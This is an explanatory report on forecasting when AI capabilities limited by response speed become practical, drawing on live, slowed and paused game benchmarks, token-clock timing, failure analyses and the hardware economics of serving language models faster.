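# Forecasting when AI capabilities limited by speed become usable in the real world

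## What it means for a capability to be limited by speed

An AI capability is limited by speed, or latency-gated, when a system can do a task with extra time but cannot do it fast enough for real conditions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are prone to this problem because they produce their output one small piece at a time and often write out long reasoning before they act. That delay is acceptable when a model is writing a mathematical proof, but not when it is driving in traffic or talking to a caller on the telephone.

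For example, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, had AI models play the video game Snake from text descriptions of the board while the game kept running. In one recorded game, the model chose to turn left, which would have been safe if the game had paused while it replied. But the reply took 824 milliseconds, and the snake moves every 667 milliseconds. The snake had already moved further down when the turn took effect, so it ran into a decoy that ended the game.

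### Terms, and a sum for the response time

Latency is the time between an observation or request and the system's response or action. Pan and colleagues measure "response latency" up to the arrival of the reply and "action age" up to the moment the action takes effect, which can be later because a game may apply moves only at its next step. The snake's reply arrived after 0.8 seconds, but the turn took effect about 1.3 seconds, or two steps, after the observation. The action deadline is the longest time after the observation at which an action still has its intended effect. For the snake, the deadline was the next step, at most 0.667 seconds after the observation.

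How long a language model takes depends largely on how much it writes. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that the model reads and writes. Time to first token is the wait before the model begins to produce output, and output speed is the number of tokens it generates per second for one request. They combine into a sum:

response time = time to first token + tokens generated ÷ output speed + network and tool delays

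Suppose a model starts writing after 1 second and writes 500 tokens at 50 tokens per second, and the network and the tool that carries out the action add another 0.5 seconds. The response takes 1 + 10 + 0.5 = 11.5 seconds. If the deadline is 1 second, the response is 10.5 seconds late.

The required speed-up is the factor by which the whole loop of seeing, deciding and acting must get faster to reach a stated success rate at normal speed. For this action it is 11.5. Faster output alone cannot achieve this, because the wait for the first token and the other delays take 1.5 seconds, which is already longer than the 1-second deadline. With a 2-second deadline, the whole loop would need to be only 5.75 times faster. But if only the output speed improved, the 500 tokens would have to be generated in the remaining half second, which requires 1,000 tokens per second, 20 times the original speed.

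*Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a working draft for the internet's main standards body, defines time per output token as the end-to-end latency minus the time to first token, divided by the number of tokens after the first. Output speed is the inverse, so 50 milliseconds per token means 20 tokens per second. The chip maker NVIDIA likewise calculates end-to-end latency by adding time to first token and generation time. Gaikwad also distinguishes the speed of one request from throughput, the tokens per second that a system generates across all its requests at once. A system can have high throughput even if every user waits a long time.

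Published speeds can't always be used in the sum unchanged. Under its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis, a company that times AI models, has since 3 November 2026 measured output speed over the full duration of a request, including the time to first token. By that measure, the model in the example above would produce 500 tokens in 11 seconds, or about 45 per second. Adding a second for the first token to a time calculated from that speed would count that second twice.

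The time to first token can include the network delay. The research organisation Epoch AI timed requests from the user's side, so its figures include upload, routing and queueing. The figures also grow with the length of the input. With reasoning switched off, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took about 2.3 seconds to start responding to an input of 50,000 tokens and about 15 seconds for one of 850,000. An agent that includes a long history in the input for every decision can therefore miss a one-second deadline before it produces its first token.

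For models that reason before they answer, though, the number of tokens usually matters more than anything else. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists an OpenAI model, released in September 2026 and since superseded, at five reasoning-effort settings. The wait in the table is the time until the first token of the answer, including the time spent reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Wait for the answer to begin (seconds) | Output speed (tokens per second) | Score on the company's composite test |
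|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.07 | 49 | 43 |
| Medium | 5.91 | 46 | 52 |
| High | 36.70 | 48 | 55 |
| Extra high | 96.50 | 47 | 55 |
| Max | 200.35 | 45 | 57 |

Output speed hardly changes from row to row, but the wait grows 65-fold. Going from low to medium effort adds nine points and less than three seconds to the wait, while going from high to max adds two points and more than two and a half minutes. Even the shortest wait is more than four times as long as the snake's deadline.

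*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the model came much closer to meeting its deadline. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 10 seconds for each move in Gomoku, a board game of five in a row. The model mentioned the deadline in its reasoning, then went over the same coordinates again and again. Its first move took 1,501 tokens and 12.52 seconds, which was too long. At that pace, about 120 tokens per second, a response a little over 300 tokens shorter would have arrived in time.

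### Too slow, too expensive or unable

A system may be of no practical use for a task because it finds the right action too late, because it does so in time but costs too much to run, or because it chooses wrongly however long it has. The broader term "latent capability" covers any ability a system shows under relaxed conditions but that is not yet usable in practice. It therefore includes the first two cases but not the third.

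A claim that a model is fast enough needs to include the price, because expense is easy to overlook when a test reports only success. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small visual games with an adjustable clock for *Gym-Anything-RT* and recorded the cost of each attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $6.40 and 15.8 minutes per attempt, or about $24 for an hour of continuous play. OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Luna cost seven cents and took 6.4 minutes, or well under a dollar an hour. Spending more can also buy some speed. OpenAI's developer guide, *Latency optimization*, mentions faster hardware and less heavily loaded machines as ways to speed up each request, and a machine that serves fewer requests has fewer customers to share its cost.

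Inability is harder to tell from slowness, because both look like failure at normal speed. GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model (anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it), each solved 1% of Aggarwal and Welleck's games at full difficulty under time pressure. On versions of the same games without time pressure, Luna solved 17% and Qwen 2%. Time pressure therefore explains some of Luna's failures. Qwen failed most of the games even without it, so running Qwen faster would not have helped in those.

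Showing that difference requires testing the same model with the same goal and controls, and changing only the time allowed. If the score rises with more time, the model was too slow for at least part of the task. If the score stays near zero even with unlimited time, something other than speed kept the model from succeeding. Switching to a faster model does not isolate the effect of speed, because the two models also differ in ability. Nor does giving the model an ordinary untimed exam, because the exam poses different problems.

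Such a comparison runs the task live (at normal speed), slowed, or paused while the model thinks. The slowdown factor is how many times slower than normal the test environment runs. At a slowdown of 12, a 1-second deadline becomes 12 seconds, and the 11.5-second response calculated above just meets it. Pausing can also make the task easier, because nothing moves between the model's last observation and its click. A gain from pausing may therefore overstate what faster thinking would achieve.

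Evaluators can also pause the game during the model's call and add the delay afterwards. *OmniGameArena* (2026) moves the game forward by the measured thinking time before it applies the action. This requires a clean measurement of the model's own computation, so the benchmark leaves out agents whose timings include queueing, network transfer or retries. Tang and colleagues instead calculate the delay from the number of tokens the model writes, using what they call a token clock. If a model writes *n* tokens and the clock allows *κ* tokens per simulated second, the action takes effect *n* ÷ *κ* seconds after the observation. They set *κ* to 64, so the 1,501-token Gomoku move would take about 23 seconds on any hardware. A forecast needs a token clock to show whether a model reasons in few tokens, and a wall clock to show whether a given service is fast enough today.

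### How a speed limit falls

A speed limit can fall in four ways:

- A provider can serve the same model faster, as OpenAI did when it offered GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times the standard speed in OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026).
- A newer or better-trained model can need fewer tokens for the same result, and by the rule of thumb in OpenAI's developer guide, half the output tokens means roughly half the latency.
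- Developers can use a smaller model, such as GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which generates over 1,000 tokens per second according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*.
- The slow model can hand the time-critical part to code or a fast controller, as when GPT-6 Astra wrote a script in Aggarwal and Welleck's tests that found moving keys on the screen and clicked them within 200 milliseconds.

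Methods for reducing latency shorten different parts of the total response time. Faster serving raises output speed, and shorter reasoning cuts the number of tokens, but neither removes the network delay. An on-device model, which runs on the phone, computer, robot or vehicle that uses it, avoids the trip to a data centre, but such hardware usually has room only for a small model. Code that runs beside the task can handle the fast loop without the language model. Shortening the input helps least in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's guide, halving a prompt reduces latency by 1–5%, except with very large inputs.

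Ways of making a model faster also differ in how much of the original ability they keep. Serving the same model faster should leave its choices unchanged, so success with the clock stopped carries over most directly to this method. A smaller model may lack the ability, though distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can keep much of it.

Cutting a model's reasoning short can destroy the capability. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model whenever it exceeded a token budget. R1 scored 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while V3, a DeepSeek model without the long reasoning, scored 0.39. Most of the truncated attempts produced no action. A model has to learn to be brief, as GPT-6 Astra apparently did. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used the fewest tokens of any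 agent in the company's index of coding agents while tying for first place.

Having a model write a program to act for it does not always help. When Wen and colleagues had R1 write programs to play games, the programs helped in Freeway, a game of crossing a busy road that has a simple algorithmic solution. In Snake and in Overcooked, a cooking game with a partner whose intentions the player must guess, the programs did worse than moves R1 chose directly. Aggarwal and Welleck add that such programs are hard to write when code cannot reliably extract the relevant visual information or when the model cannot prepare for it in advance.

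### Why evaluators stop the clock

Evaluators who pause a test while the model decides mostly do so to separate reasoning from reaction time. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) had models play commercial games from the 1990s. The models answered so late that the screen had already changed, so the researchers added a version that freezes the game during each decision. The best models of that time completed 0.48% of the live benchmark and only 1.6% of the frozen one. The two versions use partly different games, so the small rise means little, but the low frozen score shows that speed was not the main obstacle in 2025.

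Some tests also exclude response time to make comparisons fairer. The speed of a model accessed over the internet depends partly on the provider's hardware and load, so *V-MAGE* (2025), a test of visual game-playing, freezes the picture during each call to the model. Wen and colleagues count tokens instead of seconds so that others can repeat the experiment on different machines.

These reasons are sound for comparing models, but they also mean that many scores come from conditions no user will encounter. On *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark from Meta in which events continue while the agent works, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score but failed the time-sensitive tasks. Fast replies don't guarantee success either. Tang and colleagues tested Jev, a model built to return decisions in under a second, and only 8% of their tasks were ones it completed on all three attempts.

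If a model succeeds at a task with the clock stopped, this suggests that the ability exists, at some price, in that particular model. To forecast when a system will succeed with the clock running, a forecaster has to estimate the required speed-up, how quickly each term of the response-time sum is shrinking, and whether the ability will survive the change that makes the system faster. The deadline may also move if an opponent speeds up or if people redesign the task to give a slow system more time.

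## Video games tested with the clock running, slowed and stopped

The 100 small video games that Aggarwal and Welleck released in October 2026 provide the most detailed measurement of how much extra time a model needs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 9% of them at normal speed and 75% when the game paused while the model was thinking. RealtimeBench (Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares a slow model with a fast one in six well-known types of game. The separate Realtime-Bench (Tang and colleagues, 2026) mixes games with web tasks such as auctions and ticket sales, and separates the time a model spends writing from delays in the service that runs it.

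### One game, several clocks

In Rotating On-Screen Keyboard, one of Aggarwal and Welleck's games, the player must enter an eight-character code by clicking keys on a keyboard that turns quickly and irregularly in three dimensions. The model receives only screenshots and acts only through the mouse and keyboard. If it takes ten seconds to produce a click, the key will have moved since the screenshot.

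Copies of GPT-6 Astra did most of the work of building the games. One copy wrote each game, along with a solver that reads the program's internal state to prove the game can be solved. A second copy, which could not edit the code, checked the game and sent it back until it passed. The checker looked for ways around the time pressure, such as a brake that stops the moving parts or a repeating motion that lets the player work out the answer beforehand. Astra was later tested on these games, and the fact that its own copies wrote them could distort its comparison with other models. This matters less when Astra is compared with itself at different speeds.

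Each game also has an untimed version with the same goal, controls and difficulty. In the untimed keyboard game, the keys stay where they are while the player decides.

Researchers had already compared live and paused games, for example in VideoGameBench. *GameWorld* (2026) has a paused benchmark and a separate live one, and warns against comparing their scores directly because a live game continues while the model thinks, so the same number of actions covers a longer stretch of play. *OmniGameArena* had a related problem when it added thinking time back into the game: in one of its games, players completed about 18 actions instead of about 42. Aggarwal and Welleck went further by running the same game, from the same starting conditions, at several speeds.

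### Success at each speed

When a game runs slower, clicks and screenshots are still sent at full speed. According to Aggarwal and Welleck, current agents often need more than ten seconds to choose one action, so the table shows how much game time passes during a ten-second decision. The scores are for Astra at xHigh, the highest reasoning effort they tested.

| Speed of the game | Game time during a 10-second decision | Games solved |
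|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 seconds | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 2.5 seconds | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 0.6 seconds | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 0.16 seconds | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | none | 75% |

About two thirds of the improvement between normal speed and the 64-fold slowdown comes between the 4-fold and 16-fold slowdowns, where the score rises from 17% to 48%, perhaps because many of the games give the player about a second or two to act. Someone who tested only the 4-fold slowdown would have seen a gain of 8 points and might have concluded that speed mattered little. Each percentage point is one game, so chance could account for part of the smaller rises, from 9% to 17% and from 48% to 57%, but the 31-point rise is too large to be explained that way.

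Astra solved 66% of the untimed versions, which confirms that it could do most of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar gap, solving 5% of the live games and 57% of the untimed ones. The open-weight Qwen3.5-9B solved none of the live games and 1% of the untimed ones, so its main problem was ability.

GPT-6 Luna falls between these cases. Across all five difficulty levels, pausing raised its score from 6% to 29.8%, but it still failed most games. It failed some of them because it didn't know how an unfamiliar interface worked. When Aggarwal and Welleck gave Luna written rules for the games that require exploration, its live score in those games rose from 11.3% to 16.2%.

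For a human comparison, one of the two authors played 20 randomly chosen games live, without having played them before, and solved nine (45%), averaging 2.2 minutes per game. This shows that a person can solve many of these games at full speed, but it is a weak human baseline. Nine successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 66%, and a researcher who designs such games may play them better than most people.

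### Why more reasoning helps only when the game waits

At normal speed, reasoning effort made almost no difference to Astra's score. It solved 8% of the games at low effort and 9% at xHigh. At the 64-fold slowdown the scores were 42% and 57%, and with pauses they were 58% and 75%.

Longer reasoning tends to produce better choices, but it also means they are based on older information about the game. This doesn't matter if the game pauses while the model reasons. If the game keeps running, the two effects can cancel out, as they nearly did for Astra. Low effort was also cheaper, at $2.76 per attempt instead of $4.50.

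A slow player also gets fewer chances to correct a mistake. *LOLPlay* (2026), a benchmark based on the online battle game League of Legends, measured this with the model Astra. At high effort, Astra took 16.67 seconds per request on average and responded 27.1 times per episode. At low effort, it took 7.47 seconds and responded 43.9 times.

More reasoning can lower a model's score when the clock is running. Tang and colleagues compared six models, and all six did better with high reasoning effort when the environment paused. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 42% to 58%. With the clock running, raising the effort cut its score from 16% to 8%.

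Faster serving could help by delivering the model's actions sooner and by giving it time for more reasoning before the same deadline. A forecaster who measures only the low-effort setting, because it is the sensible choice today, will miss the gain from more reasoning.

### Why a 64-fold slowdown falls short of a pause

Even when the games ran 64 times slower, Astra solved 18 percentage points fewer of them than when they paused. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some tasks remain hard as long as anything keeps moving. This is plausible for games that need precise aim, but their method doesn't rule out two other explanations.

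In the live and slowed games, each observation is a single screenshot. In the paused games, the model receives three to six frames in order, covering between 80 and 800 milliseconds of play, so it can see which way an object is moving without asking for another screenshot. These extra frames seem to help, because pausing raised Luna's score from 20.4% to 31.4% on untimed games that involve change over time, even though those games do not require quick action. Astra's scores are consistent with this. It scored 75% on the paused games and 66% on the untimed versions, where it saw one screenshot at a time.

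Astra's attempts at xHigh had to end within an hour, except at the 64-fold slowdown, where the limit was six hours. This allowed less than four minutes of game time at the 16-fold slowdown and less than six minutes at the 64-fold slowdown. The human player needed more than two minutes per game on average, so the limits may have cut off some of Astra's longer attempts.

The paused score is therefore probably higher than Astra would reach through speed alone, though the time limits may have lowered its scores in the slowed games. If Astra ran 64 times faster and nothing else changed, it would probably score closer to 57% than to 75% at normal game speed.

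### RealtimeBench: when the slower model falls behind

Pan and colleagues' RealtimeBench has 180 tasks in six types of game. The game keeps applying the last command until the model sends another, so Mario, for example, keeps running towards an enemy in the meantime. Scores measure progress towards a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake, so a model can earn points without finishing a game.

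The main comparison is between GPT-6.1 Sol, which averaged 19 seconds per response, and Jev, which chooses from a list of options and took about half a second. The averages for the paused games are calculated from the scores of the six types.

| Game | Sol, paused | Jev, paused | Sol, live | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario (platform game) | 48.2 | 29.3 | 6.2 | 21.8 |
| Snake | 42.7 | 39.7 | 0.1 | 15.0 |
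| Tetris | 57.1 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Temple (obstacle run) | 43.9 | 25.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 41.6 | 0.1 | 8.6 |
| Bird (flying through gaps) | 33.2 | 6.9 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 28.3 | 1.5 | 13.5 |

Sol wins five of the six types when the game is paused and loses all six when it keeps running. Anyone who chose a model for live play by its paused score would have chosen wrongly for those five types. Jev also loses about half its score when the clock runs. At twice the normal speed, its average falls to 6.6.

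The fastest of the 13 models, JevK5, responded in a quarter of a second but scored only 7.4. StartLux 27B had the best live average, 16.6, and took 0.8 seconds to respond.

### Realtime-Bench and the Token Clock

Tang and colleagues' Realtime-Bench has 30 web tasks and 20 games. In one web task, the model has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. The researchers tested 12 models with the clock running. Astra scored highest, with 44% in its best run, and completed 36% of the tasks on all three attempts.

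To tell long responses from slow service, Tang and colleagues also ran the tasks on their Token Clock, which charges simulated time for each token. The rate *κ* is the product of two settings, *B* and *f*, so the formula becomes:

delay = *n* ÷ (*B* × *f*)

The token count *n* includes hidden reasoning, *f* is the number of observations per simulated second (1 in the main experiment), and *B* is the number of tokens the model may write between two observations (64). A response of 320 tokens therefore took effect after five simulated seconds, and the model missed the screenshots in between.

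Claude Opus 5 at high effort completed 70% of the tasks with the environment paused, 30% on the Token Clock and 14% live. The 40-point drop from paused to Token Clock comes from the length of the model's responses, timed at an assumed 64 tokens per second. The further 16-point drop in live play occurs because the real service is slower than the Token Clock, which leaves out network delay and the wait for the first token.

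Tang and colleagues also varied the token allowance, with all the models set to low effort. The live column in this table shows the average of three runs.

| Model | 32 tokens per second | 64 | 128 | Paused | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 44% | 56% | 62% | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 22% | 24% | 58% | 60% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26% | 34% | 32% | 42% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 54% | 58% | 60% | 27% |

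Generating tokens faster would probably help Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, more than Gemini. Kimi-K3 more than doubled its score when the allowance rose from 64 to 128 tokens per second. Gemini's score barely changed, so its responses at low effort were already short enough. It still scored only 27% live, which suggests that most of its delay came from the service and the network. With only 50 tasks, a difference of a few points means little.

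Wen and colleagues introduced the idea of measuring game time in tokens, and used it in 2025 with far looser deadlines. Their games advanced once every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. On DeepSeek's service at the time, 8,000 tokens took about six minutes. They found that token count explained more than 99% of the variation in running time for one provider's models. Token counts are less reliable for comparing different companies' models, because those models split text into tokens differently.

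### How many failures are due to timing

Tang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra review the failed live attempts and assign each a main cause. Of the 2,326 failures it could label, 41% were real-time failures. This figure is easy to misread as the share that faster models would fix. It combines three kinds of mistake:

- In 19% of all failures, the model reasoned for too long and missed its chance.
- In 13%, it acted when it should have waited, or waited when it should have acted.
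- In 9%, it failed to notice or keep track of a change.

Faster output would help most directly with the 19%. The other two kinds are often errors of judgement. In one driving game, Astra saw a gap in the road ahead and clear road to its right, waited a second and crashed. Jev and two other models without an adjustable reasoning effort almost never reasoned for too long, but 26% of their failures came from acting or waiting at the wrong moment.

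But the 41% leaves out some failures that speed would fix. Another 20.6% were attempts that ended before the task was complete, including those that ran out of time because the service was slow. A single AI reviewer labeled the failures and had to choose one cause for each, so both percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

### Scripts, written advice and training as substitutes for speed

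In the main test, Aggarwal and Welleck did not let the models run code. When they allowed it, Astra's score on the live games rose from 9% to 31%. Astra wrote short programs that monitored the screen and clicked while it was still working on its next response. In one game, it had to release a clutch when a turning gear reached the right angle. Its script tracked a mark on the gear, estimated the gear's speed and released the clutch at the predicted moment.

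Astra's 31% with scripts lies between its results with the game slowed 4 and 16 times. By interpolation, scripts helped it about as much as slowing the game seven or eight times. Even with a script, Astra failed an attempt at a game that involved tilting a board to guide a ball, although its program tracked the ball and steered it along a planned path. Being able to write code helped weaker settings and models less. Astra at low effort rose from 8% to 14%, and Luna from 1% to 5%.

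People who use these models for real work would normally let them run code. Where that is possible, 31% is a better estimate of what Astra could already do at normal speed than 9%.

Pan and colleagues had a slow model write instructions for a fast one between games. The fast model, Jev, first played ten practice tasks of each type live. The slow model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then analyzed the failures and tried other moves from saved points in the paused or slowed game. Sol wrote instructions, Jev tested them at full speed, and Sol revised them. The new instructions replaced the old ones only if they raised Jev's score on a separate set of tasks. One lesson for Mario was to release the jump button before starting another jump, and one for Snake was to keep an escape route open instead of chasing food into a dead end.

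After two rounds, Jev's average live score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six types of game. The process cost about $24, and Sol was not needed during play. The gain depended on practice. In a one-round test, Jev scored 13.08 with instructions that Sol wrote without trying anything out, and 19.35 with instructions that both models had practised with.

The same instructions also helped other models. With the text unchanged, StartLux 4B's score rose from 12.22 to 25.05. StartLux 27B's score rose from 16.62 to 20.43, although it got worse at Tetris and Temple. Even with the instructions, Jev's live score was little more than half of Sol's score in the paused games. The method also needs an environment that can be saved and restarted, which rules out many real situations.

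Wen and colleagues ran the slow and fast models at the same time instead. The fast model chose each move after reading the slow model's unfinished reasoning. When the time allowed per move was cut from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the combined system's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58 out of 1, while the slow model's score on its own fell from 0.92 to 0.05. *AutoPILOT* (2026) lists several other ways to pair a slow model with a fast layer, including reflexes that the model prepares in advance.

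A model can also learn to work under time pressure. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on the games Frogger and Snake. One copy learned in games that waited for it. Another learned in games that kept running and gradually sped up, and it saw each new state of the game while it was still reasoning. When the researchers cut the time allowance from 400 tokens per move to 50, the copy trained in paused games lost at least 97% of its score, while the copy trained with the clock running lost 18% on the kinds of task it had practised and 31% on a new one.

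Most of today's models learned in settings that pause while they compute. With suitable training, they may therefore need a smaller speed-up than they now appear to need. This result comes from one small model and two simple games, and it is unknown whether it holds for the largest models.

### Games as stand-ins for consequential tasks

Success in a video game may reveal little about tasks that matter. Aggarwal and Welleck leave open whether progress on their games would carry over to complete games or physical machines. They designed the games to demand speed by removing brakes and repeating motion, but in real work people can often stop a machine or plan around a regular schedule. They also chose each game's normal speed, and at the highest difficulty even the human player failed more than half of the games. A different speed would have changed the live score and the required speed-up.

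Some of the simplifications make the games easier than real tasks. Pan and colleagues' models receive an accurate description of the game in text, so they never misread a picture. Mistakes also do little harm, because a failed game can start again.

Realtime-Bench gives some evidence on how much the kind of task matters. Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people online, and five of them attempted each task. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time and the best AI agent 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people 7.3%. Tang and colleagues attribute the agents' lead on these tasks to their knowledge and their ability to take in detailed instructions quickly. The participants were new to the tasks, so experienced users would probably have done better.

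The objection is therefore strong against applying the numbers from games to other tasks. The speed-up needed on a spinning keyboard does not apply to Realtime-Bench's web tasks, where Astra at its present speed already succeeds far more often than human newcomers. The objection is weaker against the method, since Tang and colleagues ran their web tasks, like the games, with the clock both running and paused. A forecast about a particular task needs a curve measured on that task or on a close simulation of it.

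## The same model served 14 times faster

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Five weeks later the company began serving the same model at up to 14 times the standard speed. The new service, Ultrafast, generates up to 750 tokens per second, which implies a standard speed of about 54. OpenAI previewed it with selected customers. It suggested using Ultrafast for jobs where the situation changes while people wait, such as finding the cause of a system failure during the outage, or solving a customer's problem without interrupting the conversation.

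Access widened within two months. At its developer conference in late September, OpenAI announced an Ultrafast tier for the newer GPT-6 Astra. According to *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the event, the tier runs at 300 tokens per second, up to eight times the standard speed, for six times the standard price. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, lists Ultrafast as available to all Astra users and also lists it for GPT-6.1 Sol.

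These figures are maximums. Artificial Analysis measured Astra's standard speed at about 47 tokens per second, so 300 tokens per second is a little over six times as fast. Astra also has a cheaper Fast mode at twice the standard price. Vercel, which passes developers' requests to AI providers, lists a median of 84 tokens per second for Fast mode in live traffic, or 1.8 times Artificial Analysis's figure for standard speed. The median wait for the first token was 1.1 seconds.

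### Why each token takes time

A language model writes one token at a time. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory and multiply the input by them, layer after layer. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip can't start the next token until the current one is finished.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, turns this process into a model of speed and cost. On a single chip, the time per token is whichever is longer, reading the weights or doing the arithmetic:

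time per token = max(*pN* ÷ *B*, 2*Nb* ÷ *C*)

Here *N* is the number of weights, *p* the number of bytes per weight, *B* the number of bytes the chip can read from memory per second, *b* the number of requests it processes together, and *C* the number of arithmetic operations it can do per second.

Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. To generate each token for a single request, a chip has to read all the weights once. NVIDIA's H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so this takes 42 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds. The chip therefore spends almost all its time waiting for memory and could generate at most 24 tokens per second.

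Several chips can divide up the weights and read them at the same time. But each chip then has only part of each result, and the chips must combine their parts before they can continue. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, which makes 320 exchanges per token, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. With *n* chips, Erdil's approximation gives:

time per token = 320 × 0.002 ms × (√*n* − 1) + 42 ms ÷ *n*

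| Number of chips | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanging results (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 156 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 236 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |

The single-chip row is hypothetical, because an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model. The speed peaks at around 26 chips, where Erdil's own calculation gives 234 tokens per second. Beyond that, adding chips makes the model slower, because the exchanges between chips add more time than the faster reading saves. A given model on a given type of chip therefore has a maximum speed, and spending more money cannot raise it.

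### How speed depends on size, memory and price

For large models, Erdil simplifies the shortest possible time per token to:

minimum time ≈ 3 × (exchange delay)^⅔ × (reading time on one chip)^⅓

The exchange delay is the number of exchanges per token multiplied by the time a signal takes to travel between chips. Speed therefore rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Doubling the bandwidth makes the model about 26% faster, while halving the signal time makes it about 59% faster.

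Larger models have more weights to read and usually more layers. Speed falls with the square root of a model's size if the number of layers grows with the fourth root, as in one well-known family of models. A model four times as large then runs half as fast. Erdil starts from a Llama model with 8 billion weights that ran at 400 tokens per second. By this rule, a model with 70 billion weights should run at 135 tokens per second and one with 405 billion at 56. These speeds match what the leading services on NVIDIA hardware achieved in 2024.

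The square-root rule applies to dense models, which use all their weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so its total size is a less reliable guide to its speed. The rule also assumes short inputs. With long ones, the chips have to read stored data about the earlier text as well as the weights.

The price depends mainly on how many customers share the machine. Once a chip has fetched a weight, it can use it for every request in the batch. By Erdil's formula, an H100 can process almost 300 requests together before the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. Up to that point, each extra customer lowers the cost per token without slowing anyone down.

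In this simple version, the fastest arrangement costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest. Erdil calls this unrealistic because it ignores the time chips take to send data to each other. The amount of data grows with the batch. At 100 requests per chip, sending it adds about 0.016 milliseconds to each exchange. Over 320 exchanges, this adds about 5 milliseconds, which would more than double the 4.2 milliseconds per token in the 26-chip example. A provider that wants high speed therefore runs smaller batches, and each customer pays for a larger share of the hardware.

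### Faster memory, better software and drafted tokens

Ultrafast for GPT-5.6 Sol runs on Cerebras chips, each the size of a whole silicon wafer. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Cerebras, 2026) attributes the speed to the 44 gigabytes of memory on each chip. The weights stay in that memory, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from slower external memory. Each token passes through layers spread over several wafers.

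Such memory takes up a lot of silicon. An H100 is a far smaller chip, but it has 80 gigabytes of separate memory. Llama 3 70B would need four wafers for its weights alone, and a model with a trillion one-byte weights would need 23.

Cerebras attributes the gain to memory bandwidth, while Erdil's formula gives more weight to the delay in communication between chips. By the cube-root rule, making a model 14 times faster through bandwidth alone would take about 2,700 times as much bandwidth. A wafer can also shorten the communication delay, because it holds parts of the model that would otherwise be on separate chips.

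Models can also be served faster without special chips. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reported that Astra's Ultrafast tier runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. OpenAI used its own AI models to improve the software that runs on those chips. In February 2026, OpenAI had already made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing the software while keeping the same weights. If models keep getting better at this kind of engineering, they may shorten the time between a model's release and a fast version of it.

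Speculative decoding can produce more than one token per pass through the large model. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. It keeps every token before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. With a suitable rule for accepting tokens, the output has the same probability distribution as text written by the large model alone.

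Suppose the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance. One pass of the large model then yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.4 tokens on average. If drafting takes a fifth as long as that pass, generation becomes 2.8 times faster. At a 50% chance of acceptance, it becomes only 1.6 times faster, so the method helps most with predictable text. The arithmetic on rejected tokens is wasted, which adds little time when the chip is waiting for memory anyway, but more when a large batch already keeps it busy.

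### A few jumps in speed

Several companies now charge extra to run the same model faster. The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus come from *Fast Mode* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's documentation.

| Date (2026) | Service | Speed compared with standard | Price compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus, fast mode | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | up to 2.5 times | 2 times |
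| August | GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 14 times | limited preview |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 8 times | 6 times |

Sol went from about 54 tokens per second to 750 in five weeks because OpenAI put it on different hardware. Nothing suggests that another 14-fold gain would follow five weeks later, so a growth rate fitted to these numbers would mean little.

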